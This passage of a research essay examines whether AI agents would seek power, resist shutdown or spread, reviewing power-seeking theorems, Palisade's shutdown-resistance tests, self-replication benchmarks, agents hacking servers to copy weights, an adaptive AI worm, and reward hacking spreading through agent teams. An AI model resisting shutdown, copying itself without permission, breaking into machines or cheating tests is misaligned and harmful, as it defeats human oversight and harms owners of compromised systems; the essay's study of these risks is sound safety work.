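Here s is the state the agent is in, R(s) is the reward for being there, and V* is the largest total reward it can collect starting from there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ to the power t. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the values in the example are uniform between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 1/2 at "off" and 3/4 at the junction, because the best of three such draws averages 3/4.

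In this example, the more weight the agent gives to future rewards, the more likely it is to avoid "off". If γ is 0, the agent looks only one step ahead and compares "off" with the junction itself, so each is equally likely to be better. With uniform values, the chance that it avoids "off" is 1/2 + γ/4. That is 50% when γ is 0, 62.5% when γ is 0.5, and close to 75% when γ is close to 1.

Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of situations. So most ways of assigning rewards to those situations favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's real score.

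The assumptions are demanding: the world has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it acts perfectly for its rewards. The larger group of options must also contain an exact copy of the smaller one, and irregular randomness in the environment can break this condition. "Most" means most reshufflings of the rewards, counted equally, although designers do not choose rewards by shuffling. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this last point, but reply that it may still be hard to specify rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. They conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense would disempower anyone else.

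In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner softened his earlier description of the results because one of the links he had proved between power and instrumental convergence was "a bit tautological". He has since warned that the paper can mislead people into treating perfectly optimal agents as a guide to what training produces.

### From useful to pursued

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed case against drawing alarming conclusions from this. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many will pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about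 other people, fairness and the law. Bostrom's thesis moves from the first claim to the second in one sentence, and the argument for catastrophe depends on the third.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states. A country may seek power without trying to destroy all its competitors, perhaps because it cares at least a little about the welfare of people elsewhere. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. This matters in practice because renting another server may make success more likely than doing nothing would, but less likely than spending the same money on the task.

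Thorstad's first objection to the theorem is that it doesn't explain why an agent would want to take over, though it might explain why an agent already intent on taking over would resist being switched off. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too.

His second complaint is that the danger looks too easy to remove. Suppose the designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it does nothing except count different numbers of sheep. In the four-state example, replacing "off" with nine such states would make Dreamland the best choice nine times in twelve, and the theorem would imply that most agents enter Dreamland. That seems implausible because a sensible agent would see that the nine states are much the same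 and value them alike. If so, the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent would choose, inside Dreamland or outside it.

The third complaint is that counting the ways an agent's values could be reshuffled doesn't show which values it is likely to have. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would give him a robber's values, and adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more ways to shuffle his values into criminal ones. But his upbringing did not pick his values by shuffling, so these possibilities don't make it likely that he will rob her, or lucky that he doesn't. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that the theorems ignore what designers do and describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't.

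I think these objections succeed against the theorem as a forecast, but they leave the chess robot mostly untouched.

That robot resists being switched off because it can't play chess when it is off, which is clear without counting states. It would have no reason to choose Dreamland either, since there is no chess there. The informal argument still requires a goal that gives too little weight to everything else, and pessimists have to rely on claims about what training produces to show that an AI would have such a goal.

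Thorstad doubts that training will produce anything so extreme. A system that valued green tea slightly too much, for example, would be misaligned but wouldn't overthrow anyone. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, that gives everyone tumours in order to run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused, saying that its aim would be to save lives. Language models clearly understand such instructions better than Russell's machine does. But giving the right answer in a conversation is weak evidence of how a model will act, as the case of Hacker-Opus shows.

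In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow tested the convergence thesis by granting its most favourable premise, that an agent's desires are picked at random. He used standard decision theory to work out which choices such an agent would lean towards. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and making choices that allow more choices later. He found none towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including survival and resources, and concluded that the biases support Bostrom's fears weakly at best. Gallow also observes that the biases can conflict, because a choice that opens up more options tends to make the future less predictable, and he says he has no idea which bias would be stronger in a given case.

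One critic replied that Gallow's models contain no actions resembling survival or gathering resources, so they could hardly have revealed a bias towards either. Gallow challenges his critics to say which distribution of desires they have in mind, if not his. That seems fair, because an agent with random desires about every detail of the world has no particular use for money, whereas one that wants a great deal of some product does. The pessimists' case is about the second sort of agent, so they need a reason to expect AI to be like that.

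The second step of the argument, that some AI systems would try to spread, does not require the strongest of Thorstad's three claims. An agent could set up a few copies of itself on rented servers without wanting to rule the world. His objections therefore weaken the final step, from a spreading population to catastrophe, more than they weaken the second.

### Goals that come to an end

Most tasks that people give to AI agents have a natural end, such as a repaired program or a finished report. An agent that cares only about such a task has a reason to avoid interruption until the task is done, and perhaps to get more compute, but neither would help it afterwards. The task may also be too short for a plan that takes months to work.

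Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could still use extra resources to recheck the count indefinitely. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent keeps going if nothing else is worth doing. Bostrom says this works only if acquiring resources has no downside that matters to the agent.

A small penalty for each check is enough to stop an agent from checking its work endlessly. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that it has succeeded, and each further check would halve its remaining doubt. If success has a value of 1, the first check is worth 0.0005, the second 0.00025, the third 0.000125 and the fourth about 0.00006. With a penalty of 0.0001 per check, the agent stops after three. Designers can therefore remove much of the incentive to spread by giving their agents modest tasks, deadlines and a penalty for using resources.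 This protects people only if the agent has learned the limits along with the task. It also doesn't cover open-ended assignments, such as running a business or keeping a service online, where there is always more to do.

### What models do when someone might switch them off

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known experiments on whether AI models resist being shut down. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a simple task and set up a mechanism that would shut them down before they finished it. Several leading models sometimes interfered with the mechanism, in the most extreme case 97% of the time, and some did so even when told not to.

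Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, re-examined Palisade's set-up in 2025 and attributed the models' interference with shutdown to ambiguous instructions. The models were told to finish a task and to allow a shutdown, but the instructions didn't make clear which took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models that shutdown did, the interference disappeared.

That result is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive, because clarifying the instructions would give an agent with its own plans no reason to stop resisting. It would immediately stop an agent that was trying to do as it was told and had guessed wrongly about which instruction mattered more. The experiments still expose a practical problem, since people often give unclear orders, and a model that puts finishing its job above being switched off is unsafe even if it is trying to follow instructions. But they offer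 little support for the idea that these models valued staying in operation for any reason beyond finishing the task.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested directly whether AI agents would copy themselves. They ran each agent as one of the services on a cluster, a group of machines that runs many programs and can start extra instances of any of them, and gave it permission to change how many instances were running. They tested 21 versions of models, with ten trials per version in each of two situations. Three models counted as two versions each because they ran them with and without a reasoning mode.

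In the first situation, too many requests were arriving, and the agent had to bring its workload back to a healthy level. The instructions did not mention copying, but adding instances was the natural solution, and the agent had to reach at least three to complete the task. The measure of risk was how often an agent created more instances than the task required. In the second situation, an automatic process kept reducing the number of instances, and the agent had to keep its service available. To succeed, it had to set up a new, separate deployment that the cuts would not affect.

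| Version | Excess copying under heavy load | Excess copying under threat of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 100% of trials | 0% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 0% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the 21 versions showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. In their full results, 14 versions made too many copies in at least one trial under heavy load, but only seven did so in at least half of their trials. Under threat of removal, 11 did so in at least one trial and only eight in at least half. Reasoning before acting reduced the share of heavy-load trials with too many copies from 70% to 50% in the smaller Qwen3 model and from 100% to 80% in the larger. In one transcript, the smaller model's reasoning included the possibility that its measurements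 might be out of date and a plan to check before adding more copies.

The rankings change so much between the two situations that they are poor evidence of a general urge to replicate. Claude Sonnet 4 never made too many copies in the first and nearly always did in the second, while Qwen-2.5-72b did the opposite. In both situations, the agents were also doing roughly what the task called for. When an agent's "primary mission" is to keep a service continuously available and it starts too many instances, it looks more overcautious than intent on escape. For models that companies keep on their own servers, a "copy" contained only the surrounding program and its settings, and still depended on the company to run the model.

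Two variations on the first situation come closer to testing self-preservation. Zhang and colleagues first forbade the agents to consume any of the cluster's resources, and o4-mini copied itself in two trials out of ten, down from nine. They then added that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced, and o4-mini copied itself in three. They read this as a sign that the threat of shutdown can override a restriction, but a difference of one trial in ten could easily be chance. Under both variations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no copies, while Claude Sonnet 4 and the larger Qwen3 without reasoning still copied themselves in at least nine trials out of ten.

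Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Hacker-Opus showed no sign of trying to preserve itself, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face that summer behaved more as Omohundro would have predicted. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation of the attack, said in a September interview that the agents had worked hard to get better internet access, often reasoning that it was a generic capability that might help the group. Nobody had asked them to do this, and instrumental convergence predicts that agents will gather resources before knowing exactly how they will use them. Yet some of the same agents gave up their own working environments to pass information to others, which is strange for an agent that values its own survival but makes sense for one of many instances working towards a shared goal.

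## Could AI systems spread without wanting to?

Instrumental convergence gives an AI system a reason to spread only if the system has a goal that outlasts its task, and there is little evidence that current models have one. But flu viruses have no goals, and they are everywhere because the strains that made more copies left more descendants. If AI systems differ, copies inherit the differences, and some differences lead to more copies, the traits that lead to more copies will become common whether or not anyone wants them to.

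### The selection argument

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out these three conditions for natural selection in 1970. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will meet them all. Companies will run many different agents. New agents will resemble older ones, because developers reuse designs and data and because agents may imitate each other. People will copy successful agents more than the rest.

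Hendrycks imagines a company that tells its agent not to break the law, and a rival that tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent can do everything the first one can and more, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks expects this kind of competition to favour agents that deceive people and gain power. He calls such agents selfish, but the word describes only their effects. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in the same sense, though it knows nothing about genes.

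A small copying advantage is enough to make a trait common if the advantage lasts. Suppose 1% of a population of agents have a trait that gives them 10% more copies per generation than the others. The odds that a randomly chosen agent has the trait start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation. They become even when 1.1ᵗ = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 generations. Only 9% of agents have the trait after 24 generations, but 99% have it after 96. Forty-eight generations take nearly half a century for models that come out once a year, but about seven weeks for agents that copy themselves every day.

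The general rule is the Price equation, which Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses as a starting point:

Change in the average of z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average change in z from parent to copy

Here z is any trait, f is the number of copies an agent leaves, and f̄ is the average of f over the population. The first term measures the effect of selection, and is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The second measures the effect of anything that makes copies differ from their parents, weighted by how many copies each parent leaves. In the example, z is 1 for agents with the trait and 0 for the rest. The first term is about 0.001 in the first generation, which raises the share of agents with the trait from 1% to 1.1%, and the second is zero because the copies are exact. If developers found and corrected the trait in one in ten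 of the copies that had it, the second term would be about −0.0011, and the trait would slowly die out.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that produced selection of this kind. Each run had 20 agents that used the same model and differed only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, the agents did a sum with five-digit numbers and earned money for submitting any answer, right or wrong. In one market, they also paid for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a copy of one of the most profitable agents replaced it. The copy's instructions were first reworded by a model that had not been told what the market rewarded.

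The agents' accuracy fell from 37% to 10% as instructions like "You are a silent calculator" took over. In another market, where tokens were free but agents were fined for wrong answers, accuracy rose to 94%. Nobody told the agents about the payments, and they had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have been trying to survive. When Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random instead, accuracy drifted up to 67%, so the rewording probably did not cause the fall. Few real customers would keep paying for wrong sums, but many would struggle to notice a similar decline in work that is harder to check.

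### Weights, files and habits

How well selection works depends on what gets copied. A model's weights may take up a terabyte, and copies stay identical unless somebody retrains them. An agent's instructions and memory are much smaller and change all the time.

*Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, is about agents that spread by copying only the text files that define their personality and aims. It was prompted by OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model of the owner's choice into a long-running agent. About 50 kilobytes of text distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another, so an agent can create a second one with the same personality and aims by copying that text to a rented server and starting the program there. In the essay's harmless example, an owner asks her agent to copy itself, and it does so overnight using her hosting account. The worrying cases are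 agents that run scams, or whose owners have stopped paying attention. Agents can edit their own files, so the copies will vary, and the ones that are best at spreading will become more common. This will happen whether or not an agent's personality is in any way real.

An agent of this kind still needs somebody else's computer and a model to do its thinking, and selection among text files can't make it much more capable than that model. The essay therefore compares the danger to computer viruses, which cost a lot of money but don't threaten civilisation. It predicts that this problem will arrive before models that copy their own weights, because spreading this way takes much less skill.

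Sometimes people do the copying. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes a wave of cases that began around April 2025, mostly among users of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Users announced on Reddit that they had "awakened" a character in the chatbot, typically one preoccupied with spirals, recursion and its own consciousness. Many then posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots, or "spores", longer records for recreating a particular persona. Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer model, and they worked about half the time. The wave subsided in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, but users campaigned for the model and OpenAI restored it within days.

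Lopez considers most of these personas parasitic, because they reinforced their users' false beliefs while getting those users to spread them. Lopez's preferred explanation is that nobody planned this, and the chatbots by chance produced a pattern that perpetuated itself. The evidence comes from many Reddit accounts that Lopez read by hand, so it shows that the pattern existed but not how common it was.

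One commenter objected that the word "parasite" leaves out why people did this. Many users probably believed they were helping a conscious being in trouble. The commenter wrote that it would be similarly unhelpful to describe Christianity as a text that infects people and makes them build large structures in which to read it aloud. Another replied that personas claiming to be conscious would spread whether or not the claim was true. The two views are compatible. Selection can explain why so many of the personas people encounter ask for help, but predicting which persona will spread next requires knowing why people pass personas on.

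Ideas can also pass from agent to agent. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly mutated and selected instructions to produce ones that would make an agent spread a belief. They gave these to one member of a team of six coding agents, which could only send messages, and checked whether the others came to advocate the belief in their memory files. In one run, a belief in protecting whales led the team to set up a "cetacean acoustic preservation project". Harmful beliefs spread less well. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents using DeepSeek V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those using GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune.

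The beliefs that spread well tended to pick up the same language about consciousness, persistence and "resonance", whatever their original subject. This resembles what Lopez found on Reddit, and suggests that models associate these themes with spreading ideas. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

### Cheating that spreads

A habit can spread through a group of agents even if none of them is trying to spread it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents using six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade bypassing the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

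Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. An automatic check marked each submission as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected otherwise. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

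Cheating spread even when the cheats were caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. A second explanation is that agents learn a method from the record, since only a cheat can pass the faulty test. This would help explain why they copied even rejected cheats. Neither explanation requires an agent to want its behaviour to spread. Having the cheating teammate recommend the cheat in the team's chat made no difference.

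The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, this time without any marks of acceptance. Vaid planted one cheater in each network, along with 64 agents that submitted honest code. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating rose from 11% of agents to 30% in three rounds when the planted honest agents kept quiet, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. In a separate experiment with teams, warnings worked much less well if the record marked the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no mark.

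The selection argument depends most on whether the habit lasts, and the evidence for that is weaker. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen cheating accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared. In the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

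Susceptibility also varied a lot between models. One accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating from 9% to 86%, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test. The experiments are good evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss how they behave in groups, but they don't show that a habit would keep evolving over 48 generations.

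### Breeding or going feral

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but consider those conditions a bare minimum. Their main objection is that selection can also produce docility when humans control it. Developers decide which models to keep and copy, so they can select for usefulness and obedience, much as farmers breed tame animals. Fierce competition between companies doesn't change this, as long as customers want safe products.

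Boudry and Friederich also doubt that AI systems vary in the way natural selection requires. Selection needs copies that are accurate but not perfect, and digital copying is close to perfect. Most computer viruses multiply without mutating. New AI systems, however, often differ from their predecessors in large ways that engineers chose deliberately, and they borrow ideas from competitors' systems as well as from their own ancestors. In the Price equation, the second term, which covers changes made in transmission, could easily be larger than the first, which covers selection.

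The point about exact copies is strong for weights but weak for agents that rewrite their own instructions. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, argue in *Evolvable AI* that AI could evolve faster than living things. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they expect such systems to pass on what they have learned and to improve themselves by design rather than wait for lucky mutations. Deliberate changes are less reassuring when an agent makes them than when people make them for human purposes.

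Human control over copying may not be enough either. In Harris's model, AIs design their successors, and people decide how much compute each one gets. Suppose an AI's chance of being copied increases with both its real ability and its success at fooling its evaluators. Harris proves that selection will then favour both ability and deception, if there is a limit to how successful an AI can be and every AI has some chance of leaving descendants like itself. The breeder analogy leaves this out, because a cow can't mislead a farmer about how much milk it gives. Harris suggests allocating compute by objective measures instead of human judgment. This would help only if the measures were also good. The token price in Pilgrim and colleagues' market and the faulty test in Vaid's experiments were both objective, but they were poor measures.

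The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, accepts the distinction and puts developers' current techniques in the breeder group. Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent AIs competing and reproducing without supervision would be a grave danger. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry even treats natural selection as a better reason for concern than instrumental convergence, because it has actually produced selfish and aggressive creatures.

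They disagree about how close that situation is. Boudry thinks Müller and colleagues overstate it. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that uncertainty does not justify delaying affordable precautions against serious or irreversible harm. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) point out that regulators would first need a way to measure when a system has become able to evolve. Müller and colleagues want humans to have absolute control over AI reproduction, but this is no longer possible for open-weight models.

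Boudry is right about how developers produce AI today. People still do nearly all of the selecting, and the examples of harmful selection come from experiments that researchers designed to produce it or from personas that users chose to pass on. This would change if agents started copying themselves without permission. People would then try to delete them, and the agents left to make more copies would be the ones people had failed to find or had grown too fond of to switch off.

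## Can AI systems copy themselves from machine to machine?

Selection among runaway AI systems can begin only once a system can make working copies of itself. Copying the weights file is trivial, but running the copy on another machine is harder. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Lab, therefore counts a copy only if it is "a complete, functional replica" that includes the weights, the agent's program code and the software environment they run in.

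Most tests divide self-replication into four stages. First, the agent must obtain a machine powerful enough to run the copy, either by paying for it or by breaking into it. Second, it must obtain the weights. Third, it must install everything and start the copy. Fourth, it must keep the copy running even when bills come due, machines restart and owners investigate why their servers are slow.

An agent built on an open-weight model can copy the weights from its own machine or download them again. An agent built on a closed model such as Claude normally doesn't have the weights, so it would first have to steal them from the developer to copy itself in full.

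### Why success at every stage isn't enough

If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each of the four stages once it has completed the ones before, its chance of completing all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If it also notices when a stage has failed and retries it once at the same odds, it completes each stage 96% of the time and all four about 85% of the time. Kinniment and colleagues therefore had good reason to include recognising a failing strategy in their definition of autonomous replication.

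Multiplying the success rates from separate tests can still overestimate an agent's chance of completing every stage in a row. In a test of a single stage, the agent starts in a clean environment that the testers have prepared. In a full run, it reaches the third stage with any problems it created in the first two, such as a nearly full disk or a record of its own actions that has grown too long for the model to read in full.

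### The first tests

The agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested in 2023 did poorly. Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, got much stronger results by testing less of the task. In December 2024 they reported that agents built on two open-weight models had set up separate running copies of themselves, one in five of ten trials and the other in nine of ten. Their March 2025 paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, reported the same ability in 11 of 32 systems.

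These agents had instructions to replicate and direct access to the machine where the copy would run. They did not have to earn money, rent a server or get past anyone's security, so the experiments didn't show that any of these systems could spread. They did show that fairly ordinary models could find their own files, install them and recover from errors, an ability that developers' tests had suggested was still a long way off.

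RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, covers more of the steps in self-replication but tests them separately, with 86 tasks in 20 families. Leading models did well at obtaining compute, for example at navigating a cloud provider's website. They struggled to install copies on new machines and to keep access to those machines. One of the harder tasks requires an agent to place copies of itself across a network and then tests whether a copy can do the same. The Institute was careful not to claim that a model that passed every task could replicate from start to finish.

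RepliBench scores can also make a model seem more reliable than it is. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. But that score counts a task as passed if any one of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 7% of its attempts will succeed at least once in ten about 52% of the time. Ten attempts may be a fair allowance for an agent that nobody is watching, but not for one whose first failure sets off an alarm.

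According to Air and colleagues, the Institute's measurements of self-replication ability still rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, although it saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. Over roughly the same period, two leading developers gave the ability less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic originally treated autonomous replication as a threshold for stricter safeguards, but downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved the ability into a research category, so it no longer delays a model's release.

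### Breaking in and copying in one run

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, the group behind the best-known shutdown experiments, say they were the first to have a model both break into a machine and copy itself there in a single test. They told an agent to get into a particular web server and install a working model with scaffolding on it. They counted the run as a success if the new copy answered questions.

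Their most quoted result is that the success rate rose from 6% (2 of 36 runs) with Claude Opus 4 to 81% (29 of 36) with Claude Opus 4.6, in less than a year. These figures leave out runs in which the model refused to take part. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so instead of copying themselves they installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B did copy its own weights.

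| Model | Runs without refusal | Took over the server | Copied the weights | Started the copy | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 (33%) |

Opus 4 took over the server every time, so the later improvement came from better system administration, namely moving a very large file and getting a model server to work, rather than from better hacking. Opus 4.5 shows how one weak stage can lower the overall success rate. Its success rates at the four stages, each measured only among attempts that completed the previous stage, were 100%, 86%, 81% and 23%. They average 73%, but it produced a working copy in only 16% of attempts.

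Refusals lower the models' overall success rates by very different amounts. Opus 4.6 refused in 4 of 40 runs, which lowered its success rate across all runs to 72%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82, so it succeeded in 33% of the remaining runs but only 15% of all runs. Refusals offer little protection with open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can train the model not to refuse.

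Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies, as it must for the population to spread. They started Qwen3.5-122B from the exact state of an earlier successful copy and gave it a new server with a different weakness. It succeeded in 19% of runs on the first server, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. At those rates, an agent with one try at each server would succeed on all three about one time in a thousand. The servers differed, so the falling rates don't necessarily mean that the copies were getting worse.

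A population of AI agents grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one working copy before somebody removes it. That depends on how many attempts it gets as well as on its skill, so the success rate of a single attempt may be the wrong measure. An agent that succeeds 6% of the time will produce 1.2 copies on average if it can make twenty attempts.

In a demonstration outside the laboratory's own machines, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented server in Canada and copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India. Each of these servers had a different weakness, and each new copy carried on to the next server by itself. The sequence began with a single instruction and took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Air and colleagues stopped it after the third copy. This is the clearest case so far of a model spreading its own weights along a chain of machines. It shows that such a chain is possible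 but provides little evidence of how often one would succeed.

The servers were easy targets. Air and colleagues had planted one simple weakness in each, left out the defences a real company would have, and stored login details on the servers in a way that real web applications rarely do. They also told the agent which server to attack. Outside the experiment, an agent would have to find its own targets, and it could use only machines with enough disk space and graphics processors (the chips that run most AI models). Air and colleagues think this search would probably be the main bottleneck, because few servers exposed to the internet have suitable hardware.

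The size of the file is another obstacle. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes. Sending them takes 16 minutes over a connection that carries a gigabit per second, but 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. That much traffic would stand out in most offices, but it might not in an AI data centre, where people move large models all day.

The outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought it too soon to panic. One of them, Casanova-Mazet, said that "what is genuinely new is the trajectory", which seems a fair reading of the table. Opus 4.6's 81% success rate was on one undefended server and shouldn't be taken as its chance of success elsewhere, but Opus 4 nearly always failed on servers that were just as easy.

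### A worm that plans its own attacks

An ordinary computer worm exploits a fixed list of weaknesses, so people can stop it by fixing them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that plans a separate attack for each machine it reaches, using an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. In each of 15 runs, they released the worm on an isolated network of 33 servers, Windows machines and household-style gadgets, all with common weaknesses, and left it alone for a week.

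On average, the worm gained high-level control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies ran to seven generations. Spreading from one machine to about twenty in a week amounts to a little over four doublings. The worm also broke in through three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training ended, which it learned about from published warnings. Defenders therefore can't assume that a model knows only about the weaknesses it learned in training.

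Most of the copies did not include the language model. A gadget can't run a model of this size, so a copy on a gadget consisted only of the worm's program, which sent its queries to a more powerful machine. During the week-long runs, a shared pool of graphics processors ran the model. In a separate test, Guan and colleagues found that the worm could install its own copy of the model on a captured machine, succeeding in 68.8% of 32 attempts. Together, the two results make a self-sustaining worm plausible, but the week-long runs alone do not demonstrate one.

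Much of the worm's ability came from elaborate scaffolding written by Guan and colleagues, which divides an attack into phases and supplies the technical knowledge that small models lack. They argue that such models already reason well enough to be dangerous and did badly in earlier tests mainly because they lacked information. If so, a criminal with a good scaffolding program could do a lot of harm with a small model, but a rogue agent would first have to write or steal such a program.

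The network was also easier to attack than a real one, since the researchers had put the weaknesses there. Guan and colleagues weakened the worm by giving it no means of hiding and building in limits on its spread. They also withheld the details that would help someone rebuild it.

### Fifteen television boxes

If AI needs expensive graphics processors to run, it can spread to few machines. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which appeared on October 12, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether it could spread without them. They work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models. They concluded that small models "may be months away" from being able to replicate on cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android television boxes.

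Their experiments tested separate parts of this claim. One tested whether such devices could run a useful model at all. According to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026), the researchers bought 15 television boxes for about $55 each and ran a version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters (weights) across them. Each box ran one piece of the model. No single box could have held all of it, because each had four gigabytes of memory and the model would need 13 even at half a byte per weight.

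This worked, but at only 0.39 tokens per second, or about 1,400 an hour. At that rate, an agent that needed 100,000 tokens of reasoning and commands to set up its next copy would take three days to write them. Zhou and Freeman also expect this kind of replicator to be slow, doubling in number over days.

The makers of ordinary malware usually have to prepare it for each type of device, but Zhou and Freeman found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get a model running on eight of nine unfamiliar types of hardware. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The weights did not change, so the improvement came entirely from the notes. Selection could act on this kind of inheritance, although here the notes helped with a task the researchers had set.

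The experiment closest to actual spreading used eight cloud computers behind a firewall that imitated Android devices. The researchers planted a worm on one of them to find the others, copy itself to each and set up a working model there. Of the open-weight models they tried for controlling the worm, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines in four trials out of five, but with so few trials, the true success rate could be as low as 30% or close to 100%. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to carry them out in sequence.

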